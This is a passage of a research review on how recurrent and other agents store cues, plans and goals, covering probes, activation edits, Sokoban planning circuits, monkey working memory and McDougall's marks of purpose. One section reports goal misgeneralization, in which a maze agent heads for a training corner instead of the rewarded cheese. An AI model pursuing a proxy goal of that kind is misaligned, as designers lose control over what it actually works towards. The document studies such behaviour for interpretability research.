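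Random recurrent weights alone would not produce these opposite trends, so training must be shaping what the memory states contain. But it does not remove all irrelevant information. With four extra variables in the T-maze, the memory states still shared more information with the irrelevant belief than with the relevant one, because the random drift generates so much irrelevant information. A probe for one of these variables might therefore succeed even in a fully trained agent. Mikulik and colleagues' meta-trained agents likewise seemed to store more than the Bayes-optimal agent needed.

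### Hidden automata

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used tasks in which the experimenter knows the environment state at every step and can calculate the best possible return. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. It earns 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The history always determines the state, so the agent only has to compute and remember it.

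In the parity task, the two states are "even" and "odd", according to how many 1s have appeared, and "even" is the accepting state. Suppose the symbols so far are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the agent controls the last step. There have been three 1s, so the agent should choose another 1. If it had forgotten whether any one of the earlier symbols was a 0 or a 1, it would have to guess.

To find the best possible success rate, Allchin works backwards from the end. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left. V(q, 0) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 if not, and for earlier steps

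V(q, r) = ½ · (highest V(q′, r − 1) for any symbol) + ½ · (average V(q′, r − 1) over all symbols)

where q′ is the state that the symbol leads to. With one step left in the parity task, an agent in control can always finish on "even", and a random symbol does so half the time. From either state,

V = ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾

Both states are worth ¾ with one step left, so they are also worth ¾ with two or more. The best possible success rate is therefore 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 67% of the optimum.

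Allchin also trained a linear probe to read the true state from each agent's activations. To check whether the networks could represent the state at all, Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct answers. A GRU predicted the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. If a GRU trained on reward fails the probe, the cause must be how it learned rather than a limit on what it can represent.

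The learning algorithm made a large difference. With A2C, a simpler policy gradient method than PPO, agents did no better than random play on parity and the probe stayed at chance, even after five times the usual training. PPO agents reached about 80% of the optimum, and the probe's accuracy was 13 to 20 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The network trained on correct answers was about 46 points above that baseline.

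### When no symbol merges states

In the parity task, a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so no symbol leads from different states to the same one. Automata with this property are called permutation automata. A task in which the agent succeeds if the last symbol is 0 also has two states, but a 0 always leads to the accepting state and a 1 always leads to the other, so the agent can forget everything before the latest symbol.

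Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained five GRU agents on each with PPO. An automaton counts as a probe failure if average recovery is below 0.5. It counts as solved if average recovery is at least 0.5 and the agents earn at least 85% of the optimum.

| Automata | Number | Failed the state probe | Encoded the state but controlled poorly | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
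| No symbol merges states | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Some symbol merges states | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The pattern does not depend on the type of probe or the exact threshold. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained, and thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results. However, the overall failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for automata in general, because Allchin deliberately included many of a rare type that seemed likely to be difficult.

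Most of the agents that failed the probe also did badly at the task. Their median score was 48% of the optimum, and the score reached 85% in only 2 of the 106 failures. Together with the 26 solved automata, those 2 make 28 with high scores, and the agents had encoded the state in 26 of the 28. In this sample, a high score was therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the agents had encoded the state.

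Low scores were harder to interpret because an agent could lack the information, or have it and still act badly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the agents earned only 41% of the optimum, even though the probe's accuracy was 62 points above its baseline. They also did badly on a barcode checksum with 20 states, but there the probe's accuracy was barely above its baseline.

Allchin tested whether agents act on the state that the probe reads. The test shifts an agent's activations in the direction that corresponds to a different state, then checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as the automaton's rules predict. Agents trained on reward alone, tested on sequences that had to end in 101, made the predicted change in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts of the same size. Two of the five runs were no better than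 random. Seven agents that had also learned to predict the state during training made the predicted change in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts. A decodable state can therefore affect the actions of some agents and have no detectable effect in others, though an agent that doesn't respond to this shift might still use the state in another form.

### Why reward may fail to teach the state

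Allchin's proposed explanation is that random symbols hide the effects of early choices. Suppose a parity agent chooses a symbol with s steps to go. If any later symbol is random, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent chose. The choice affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every remaining step, which has probability (½)^s. With ten steps left, this is less than one in a thousand.

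For permutation automata in general, Allchin shows that the direct learning signal for such a choice is at most proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where c is the chance that the agent controls a step, and σ is the largest fraction of the difference between states that can survive one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, which gives c^s. For a counter that tracks remainders after division by 5, σ is about 0.81, so with c = ½ the bound falls to 37% of its initial value after ten steps and 5% after thirty.

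Giving agents earlier feedback helped. On parity, extra rewards for reaching better states raised the probe's accuracy to 30 points above its baseline. On the division-by-5 task, PPO agents earned 50% of the optimum on average. When Allchin added an extra symbol that revealed the state one time in ten and was otherwise random, the agents earned 90%. Training the network to predict this symbol raised the figure to 93%.

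The derivation assumes that later choices don't depend on the symbols that appear in between. This is roughly true of an untrained agent, but an agent that responds to those symbols can avoid the problem. In the parity task, for instance, it can repeat a random symbol later to cancel that symbol's effect.

The calculation of V is also a problem for this explanation. Both parity states are worth ¾ until the last step, so an early choice makes no difference even to an agent that plays perfectly afterwards. The signal for remembering the count has to come from the last choice, which no random symbol follows, and the bound doesn't limit that signal. Allchin acknowledges that late choices can still train the recurrent weights and presents the mechanism only as a candidate. The mechanism also doesn't explain most of the 20 failures among automata that do merge states, where early choices kept their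 influence.

### Beliefs and actions in a language model

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where the model must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model sees the whole grid at every step, so the task tests its use of information, not its memory.

Probes estimate the model's belief about its position, the key and the door. A separate calculation, called inverse reinforcement learning, assigns each environment state a value that best explains the moves the model chose. The belief-action gap is then

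gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

with both expectations taken over the decoded belief. Suppose the probes put the agent in cell X with 80% probability and in cell Y with 20%. Moving right is worth 1 in X and 0 in Y, and moving up is worth 0 in X and 1 in Y. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.2, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

Okcu and colleagues compared moves made after reasoning with moves they forced the model to make before it could reason:

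| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probe accuracy for holding the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy for exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location correct to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The gap covers all decisions, while the accuracies cover only states left out of the probes' training. After reasoning, the model's moves matched the decoded belief more closely, even though the probes were less accurate.

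The size of the gap depends heavily on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among four moves would get 25% right. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values. A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over more cells tends to bring the moves' expected values closer together.

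There is some more direct evidence that the model had information it did not act on. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. Its preferred move also changed 682 times during reasoning, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct.

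Adding a sentence to the reasoning text that favoured the model's second choice always switched its preference when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Shifting the activations towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift. However, at the location where the activations were shifted, Okcu and colleagues could reliably decode how decided the model was, but not which move it favoured. The failed shifts therefore don't show that the model doesn't use a decodable preference for a particular move.

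### Remembering the cue or the response

In an ordinary T-maze, a left sign always means that the agent should turn left. So a probe that reads "left" from the memory state can't show whether the agent has stored the sign or the turn it plans to make. To separate the two, the task has to vary which turn is correct for a given sign.

The T-maze in *ALER* has a marker that reverses the meaning of the sign telling the agent which way to turn. An agent can update its planned turn as soon as it sees the marker, which takes two internal states, or store the sign and the marker separately, which takes four. Both strategies can produce perfect scores.

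A probe could distinguish the strategies, but only if its accuracy is compared with the right baseline. The marker appears in 80% of episodes, so if an agent stores only the planned turn, a probe can still identify the sign's direction with 80% accuracy by predicting the opposite of that turn. Showing the marker in half of the episodes would remove this correlation. But if the agent then stores the sign and the marker separately, as one bit each, a linear probe can predict the correct turn with at most 75% accuracy, even though the two bits determine it.

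Neuroscientists have faced the same question with monkeys. Funahashi (2017), in *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, reviews recordings from an area at the front of the brain that delayed-response tasks depend on. In the usual task, a cue flashes at one of several positions, and after a delay the monkey has to look at where it was. The experimenters hold the monkey's head still and require it to look at a central point during the delay, so it can't keep its body or eyes turned towards the answer as Hunter's rats did. Many neurons in the area fire throughout the delay, and most of these respond more to some cue positions than to others. Their activity is weaker or stops early when the monkey makes a mistake.

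In the delayed anti-saccade task, the monkey must look in the opposite direction from the cue. Comparing it with the ordinary task separates two kinds of neuron:

| Cue | Correct eye movement | Neuron for a left cue | Neuron for a left movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Active | Active |
| Left | Right | Active | Quiet |
| Right | Left | Quiet | Active |
| Right | Right | Quiet | Quiet |

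Most of the direction-sensitive delay activity tracked the cue. In a related 2002 experiment, monkeys had to look 90 degrees clockwise from the cue, and 86% of this activity tracked the cue while 13% tracked the eye movement. In a 1976 experiment where monkeys pressed panels by hand, 70% tracked the cue and 30% tracked the movement. These results are evidence against the objection that delay activity is only preparation for a movement. *Contributions of narrow- and broad-spiking prefrontal and parietal neurons on working memory* also found activity specific to the remembered stimulus in tasks where the stimulus alone did not determine the response.

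Brain areas differ in how much of their delay activity reflects the cue and how much reflects the planned movement. In the parietal cortex, most of it reflects the planned movement. A brain can therefore hold the cue and the response at the same time, and what researchers find depends partly on where they record.

### Whether a memory needs sustained firing

Neurons that fire throughout a delay are an obvious candidate for the memory itself. *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories* (Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2015) describes a simulated network in which reward prediction errors train memory units to respond to the relevant cues. The units are designed to hold their input until the trial ends, so the model explains how reward could select what to remember, but not how real neurons could keep firing.

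Older experiments averaged firing over many trials, which may also have made it look steadier than it was. If a neuron fires in short bursts at different times on each trial, the average looks like continuous activity. According to *Delay-Period Activity and Executive Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*, Earl Miller and colleagues make this argument, while Christos Constantinidis, Funahashi and others maintain that persistent firing carries the memory. Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, proposes that temporary changes in the connections between neurons can hold information while the neurons are quiet.

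Newer electrodes can record hundreds of neurons at once, so researchers can examine single trials. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to read the cue from the firing of prefrontal neurons in three monkeys. During the delay, the cue was readable for about 190 milliseconds at a time, with gaps of about 150 milliseconds. In the gaps, average firing fell to its spontaneous level. Classifiers trained only on the gaps did not reliably read the cue, which makes a second firing code unlikely. But the pairs of neurons that tended to fire in close succession during the gaps differed from cue to cue. This is consistent with the cue being stored in the connections between neurons, although correlated firing is only indirect evidence of the strength of those connections.

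Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, dispute that the firing stops. When they pooled all the neurons recorded on a single trial, activity stayed above its earlier level throughout the delay, provided the cue was in a position to which the recording site responded strongly. Silent periods were no more common than expected by chance. They too found moments when the cue was hard to read from the activity, and neurons' preference for particular positions was about 78% weaker at those times. These moments partly coincided in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and the mix of readable and unreadable periods differed between correct and incorrect trials.

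Both groups therefore find that the readable information comes and goes, but they disagree about whether the firing that continues is enough to preserve the memory. Decision Titan shows that an artificial agent can store a cue in connections that change during the episode, so a probe that reads only activations could miss the cue. Researchers can inspect every number in such an agent, but in a monkey they record only a few hundred neurons, so a cue that disappears from the sample may still be present in the firing of other neurons.

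## Editing the internal state of trained agents

A probe can decode the sign's direction from a T-maze agent's memory state even if the policy doesn't use that information. Editing the memory state tests whether the policy uses it. For example, a linear probe with weight vector w might output "left" when w · m is high, where m is the memory state. In an episode where the sign pointed left, a researcher pauses the agent halfway down the corridor, subtracts enough of w from m to change the probe's output to "right", and lets the agent continue. If the policy uses the information the probe decodes, the agent should turn right at the junction.

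A wrong turn alone is weak evidence, because any large disturbance might erase the cue, and an agent without the cue turns the wrong way half the time. The researcher repeats the test with random vectors of the same length as the original edit. If the agent turns right in 95% of episodes after the real edit and 10% after the random ones, the edit's direction matters, not only its size. Tasks with more possible outcomes allow more specific predictions. For example, damage alone is unlikely to send an agent competently to the one place in a maze that the researcher chose.

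A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The edit may have been too weak, the network may hold a second copy of the information, or the policy may have used the information before the edit.

### Size and place

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, show why the size of a control edit matters. They edited π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In two of their simulated scenes, the instruction tells the robot to put one of two bowls on a plate, either the one on the stove or the one on the wooden cabinet. Without changing the text, they added the average difference between the activations for "stove" and "wooden cabinet" to only the activations for the words naming the location. When they doubled this difference, the edit made the robot complete the other task in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, while random vectors of the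 same size never did.

They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as combinations of a few features, to swap one word's features for another's. The best swaps redirected the robot in 20 of 20 runs. With one type of autoencoder, however, swapping random features sometimes worked almost as well, redirecting the robot in up to 17 of 20 runs. Most of these successes came from random edits typically 16 to 54 times as large as the real difference between the words.

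Whether the edit worked also depended on where it was made. In a model with layers numbered 0 to 17, replacing the activations of the goal word alone worked up to layer 6 for locations but only up to layer 2 for objects. When Perales Valdes and Garg also replaced the activations of the other words and the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13. The information had apparently spread beyond the goal word, so a failed edit to that word at layer 10 would not have shown that the robot no longer used the instruction.

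Even a successful edit may not reveal anything the agent had learned to represent. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tests steering methods on a gridworld policy with two routes to its goal. Training rewarded only reaching the goal, and the researchers introduced the preference for a route afterwards. Steering such a policy shows that editing its activations can produce a route preference, but doesn't show that the policy already had one.

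### A plan drawn on the board

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board stays in view, so the agent doesn't need memory to recall earlier observations, but a memory state can still carry unfinished computation from one move to the next.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its network uses a 2019 design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Three LSTM layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the board and update them mainly from neighbouring squares. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The agent learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game, and solved 97.3%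 of new levels.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off it again and, if so, which way.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers at the square in question. In the second layer, its F1 scores for the four push directions were between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A probe given the visible contents of the square scored at most 0.31, and one given the surrounding 3 × 3 patch of the board scored about 0.42.

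Across the whole board, these readings look like arrows joining boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for those moves did only slightly better on the memory state than on the visible board, so the plan seems closer to a marked map than to a list.

The arrows appear gradually, spreading forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once. In some examples the agent first marks a short route that it can't use, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

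Another test used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With a length of 14, it had to stand still for three steps to solve at least half. In the published examples, the arrows extended backward from the far end, and the agent changed its first push once they reached the entrance.

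### Replacing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where it could walk either a short or a long way round, and 200 where it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. The edit adds a probe's own weights to the memory state at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the 32 numbers at that square and w_k is the vector for reading k, such as "right" or "never". The edits added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for one direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

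| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The averages for the random vectors don't show how widely their individual success rates varied. For the agent's route at layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 points. Since success rates can't be negative, at least one of the five must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels.

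The placement of the edits may explain this, since a random vector that made the squares of the short route unusable would leave the agent only the long one. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only arrows, success fell for both routes, but much further for the agent's than for the box's. Some of the high scores for the agent's route therefore reflect avoided squares rather than a new plan. The box edits are better evidence of a new plan, at least at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

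Bush and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's play. They made 200 more levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, let it solve many of them. At layer 2, the corridor arrow was highly successful, while the box arrow did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the corridor arrow. Random damage is unlikely to explain why the agent solved levels it would otherwise fail.

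In the published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after an edit. Part of this change is automatic, because adding a probe's vector to a square raises that probe's reading there, so the informative changes are on squares that the researchers did not edit.

Edits did not always work better at layers where the probes were more accurate. In a version of the agent with nine layers and one tick per move, edits to the box's route worked far more often at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8.

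### How the network builds a route

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found a plan in a separately trained DRC agent. The plan predicted the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead, and editing it changed the agent's actions. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

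Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the same network builds its plan. They didn't need probes, because single channels already represent moves. A channel is one of the 32 numbers stored at every square, taken across the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of routes, and many of these stand for one direction of movement. The network uses them as follows:

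1. It marks a short piece of path next to each box and target.
2. At each tick, the recurrent weights extend these pieces, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which the same weights pass back along the path. This weakens a dead end and lets another route replace it.
4. If two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

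Some channels hold only distant moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, these channels keep the second move until the agent has made the first.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to make the agent take a different next action:

| What they edited | Intended action taken |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move, just before the output | 99.7% |
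| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe vectors for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's movements | 53.2% |
| Probe vectors for the agent's movements | 20.7% |

The top score is the least informative about planning, because editing a channel that holds only the next move is almost the same as choosing the action directly. The scores for the agent's movements are lower partly because the tests included cases where the agent was pushing a box, when those channels have no effect. Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the probes in earlier work for giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain why edits based on those probes worked less well.

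Researchers also used their knowledge of the circuit to predict a repair. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and it failed on a family of zigzag levels once the board was larger than 15 × 15, because activations faded before a route was complete. Increasing the weights that maintain and extend routes by 20% let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. Much larger increases made the activations chaotic.

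Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channel and extension weights, and most showed clear suppression between directions. The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to the board can alter the plan. The evidence also comes from only one network design and one game.

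### A network that learned about a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes edits to an agent with no memory state. Langosco and colleagues had trained this network, which has 15 convolutional layers, to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. It receives an image of the whole maze at every step and a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

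Mini and colleagues moved the cheese away from the top right corner, where it used to be, and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many others it passed the turn to the cheese and went to the corner, and in some it reached neither.

This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that heads for the corner still finds its way through an unfamiliar maze. During training, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese led to nearly the same place, so the reward did little to distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese confined to a single corner square or a 2 × 2 block, and these networks did not pursue cheese outside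 the top-right region at all.

The agent's choice between cheese and corner could be predicted correctly from three distances in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% by always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the turning and close to the top right. Straight-line distance from the turning to the cheese seemed to matter even for a given walking distance, although a shorter straight line doesn't help an agent that has to go round walls.

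### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 whose activations followed the cheese when they moved it.

Replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's preferred action at the turning in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

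A second measure, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese could be anywhere, but about 70% of their effect remained when its location stayed the same.

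Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often walked to the part of the maze matching that activation's position and ignored the real cheese. The researchers could move the edit without changing its size. This is a useful control because general damage would not send the agent to a different place each time.

The edit could not send the agent to every square, and it worked best for those near the path from the start to the top-right corner. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step towards the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These are probabilities per step, so an agent averaging 0.647 has only about a 1.3% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, though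 it may still arrive after a detour. Real cheese on the square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The edits seem to change the cheese location that the network represents, not how strongly cheese attracts the agent. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding it did not change how often the agent went for the cheese. When they copied in activations from a maze whose cheese was far from the top-right corner, the agent tended to ignore the new location, as it often ignores real cheese there. The 11 channels may therefore encode the cheese's location, while other parts of the network determine whether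 the agent goes to it.

The same objection is weaker for the Sokoban agent. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the visible objects alone, the correlation was below 0.2 for every channel. Adding the agent's future moves raised the average correlation for the box-movement channels to about 0.66. These channels therefore hold information the network has computed from the board, not just a copy of it.

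### Carrying a plan and reading a target again

The maze network rebuilds its cheese channels from the image at every step, so a single edit can directly change only one action. Mini and colleagues therefore had to repeat their edit at each step. A DRC agent could in principle keep an edited plan from one step to the next, but Bush and colleagues' main test doesn't show this, because they renewed the "never" vectors at every step and kept renewing the arrow until the agent had followed it.

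Erasing the plan gives better evidence that it carries over from step to step. Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous values of chosen channels to zero at each step, so the network had to recompute them without their own past values. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels, to match the size of the other group, reduced the share by 41.3%.

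The network keeps its plan mainly by recomputing it at each tick from the last version, unlike the hand-built LSTM for Bakker's maze, where the cue persists. Most of the information passes through the layers' outputs, which feed back into the next tick. Replacing the forget gates' values with their averages at the start of each step reduced the solve rate by only 2.7%.

In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan only at the start, giving the agent a memory state with two unfinished routes for the same box. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. The network extended both and chose the longer one. When the long route was left three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour the route that connects first, which is usually but not always the shortest, even though its training reward penalised every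 step. The test used only one level, but it shows the network continuing from a plan that the researchers had written into its memory state.

A plan carried in the agent's internal state can also go out of date. Bush and colleagues removed a wall while the agent was partway through some levels, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the new route in three of their five published examples and kept to the old plan in the other two.

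Planning doesn't require a memory state. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, whose 24 blocks of layers process each view of the board from scratch. Probes for box movements improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network built its plan across layers instead of ticks. Edits also worked in this agent, particularly in the first block.

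None of these experiments edited the memory of a cue that had disappeared, since the boxes, the cheese and the robot's instruction all stayed available. Allchin's edits came closer, because the agent could not observe the automaton's state, but they were much less reliable.

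## What persistence shows about internal goals

An agent that turns correctly in a T-maze long after the sign has disappeared shows one of several marks of purpose that the psychologist William McDougall listed in 1923. According to Psychologs' *Behaving with Purpose*, a popular summary of the list, purposive action differs from a reflex partly because it continues for some time without external stimulation. The agent can meet this criterion while failing most of the others.

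### McDougall's marks

McDougall (1912), in *Psychology*, contrasts a billiard ball with a guinea pig. A push sends the ball in a straight line until its momentum runs out or a cushion deflects it. A guinea pig lifted from its hole and put on the grass runs back. If it is pushed away, it turns towards the hole again, and if something blocks its path, it keeps trying to get past until it reaches the hole or tires.

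Four of the marks below come from McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*. The first two come from the 1923 list.

| Mark of purpose | Does the one-bit T-maze agent show it? |
|---|---|
| Starting without a known stimulus | No, the sign determines what it does |
| Continuing after the stimulus has gone | Yes |
| Striving until it reaches the end, then stopping | Unknown, because the episode stops at the turn whichever arm the agent enters |
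| Changing the means when something is in the way | No, it makes the stored turn even if a wall is there |
| Involving the whole animal | Hard to apply to a program with one output |
| Improving with repetition | No, its weights stay fixed |

Changing the means is the most informative of these. William James made it the test of a mind in 1890, using an example that *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* retells. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at a card held in between, but Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs it or finds a way round. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it reaches the magnet, while Romeo changes his path to reach the same end. In his 1932 book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, the psychologist Edward Tolman defined purpose partly by persistence and partly by the animal's readiness to learn better routes to the same end.

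McDougall thought these marks separated living things from machines. In 1912 he still allowed that science might one day explain purposive action mechanically. But in his chapter of *Psychologies of 1930* (Murchison, 1930), he held that no such explanation was possible, and that some awareness of the goal, however vague, always guides the striving. Trained agents are a problem for the argument from outward marks because some of them change their route when a wall moves, even though everything they do follows from their weights, memory state and input. The marks can therefore still show how a process is organised, but not that it is more than mechanical.

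### From a delay to a goal

Written out, the argument that persistence reveals a goal has four premises:

1. After the delay, the agent's behaviour depends on the cue.
2. The agent can no longer observe the cue, so something inside it carries the information.
3. That internal state guides the agent's actions towards an outcome.
4. A state that guides actions towards an outcome is a goal.

Premise 1 can be tested by experiment. An agent that habitually turns left will often be right by luck, and a carelessly built maze might have some other feature that varies with the sign. The experimenter can rule out both explanations by changing only the sign, at random, and finding that the agent's turns change with it.

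Premise 2 fails when the agent's surroundings or body hold the information, as with Hunter's rats. "Inside" is also ambiguous, because a rat's posture is inside the rat, but a simulated robot's posture is outside the network that chooses its movements. The network can observe that posture again at every step. The experimenter can rule out position and posture as the source of the information by moving the agent to a standard position and posture before it chooses. If the choice still depends on the sign, and nothing else in view records it, the memory state must carry the information.

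Premise 3 makes two claims. One is that the state guides action, which needs an intervention, because a probe can decode information that the policy never uses. The other is that it guides action *towards an outcome*, and here the plain T-maze gives no help. Let m be what the agent has stored, c the circumstances at the junction, and a the action. Two quite different rules might be at work:

- stored response: a = f(m), whatever c is
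- stored outcome: choose the a for which outcome(a, c) = m

In the training maze c never changes, so a left turn always leads to the left arm and the two rules always choose the same action. Any left turn has an outcome, but the stored response guides the agent towards it only in the sense that the billiard ball is guided towards the pocket it happens to fall into. The two rules choose different actions as soon as a different movement is needed to produce the same outcome.

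Premise 4 is the weakest, because a stored fact can also guide an agent towards an outcome. If the memory state records "the reward is in the left arm" and the weights supply a fixed tendency to approach rewards, then the memory state holds a fact and any goal is in the weights. McDougall would have objected to this premise too. He points out that people can picture an end in detail without any inclination to pursue it, and concludes that the idea of an end only steers an action that some other tendency drives.

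Suppose the agent sees, halfway down the corridor, that someone has moved the reward to the right arm. If its memory stores a fact about where the reward is, that memory should now change. If it stores the target "get to the left arm", it need not change, because the left arm hasn't moved. Premise 4 therefore needs the further condition that the state sets what the agent works towards, rather than only informing it about how things are. The state's persistence through a delay doesn't show that it meets this condition.

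### Four agents with the same score

Consider a maze whose corridor runs north to a junction with a west arm and an east arm, in a room with distinctive objects on the walls. The sign is at the south end, and on this run it points left, towards the west arm. Four agents all turn correctly every time in training:

- The posture agent leans its body towards the side the sign indicated and follows the lean at the junction.
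- The turn agent stores "left".
- The place agent stores "west arm" and uses the objects on the walls to find a route there.
- The value agent stores "west arm" together with what the food there is currently worth to it, and goes only if the food is worth having.

Four changes can tell them apart. The experimenter can turn the agent's body in the corridor so that it leans the other way. The experimenter can also carry the agent to a second corridor on the far side of the junction, so that it arrives facing south with its lean unchanged relative to its own body. A barrier can block the entrance to the west arm, leaving a longer route that starts in the east arm. Finally, the agent can learn during the delay that this kind of food now harms it.

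| Change | Posture agent | Turn agent | Place agent | Value agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body turned the other way | East | West | West | West |
| Start from the opposite side | East | East | West | West |
| Barrier, with a way round | Stops at the barrier | Stops at the barrier | West, the long way | West, the long way |
| Food loses its value | West | West | West | Stays away |

The opposite start is the most useful condition for distinguishing a response from an outcome. From there, the turn agent repeats its stored turn and reaches the wrong arm, while the place agent reaches the correct arm by making a turn it did not store.

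A failure on the detour is harder to interpret. An agent might store the west arm as its target but be unable to plan a route that starts by going east. Before concluding that the agent has no such target, the experimenter should check that it can find the detour while the sign is still in view.

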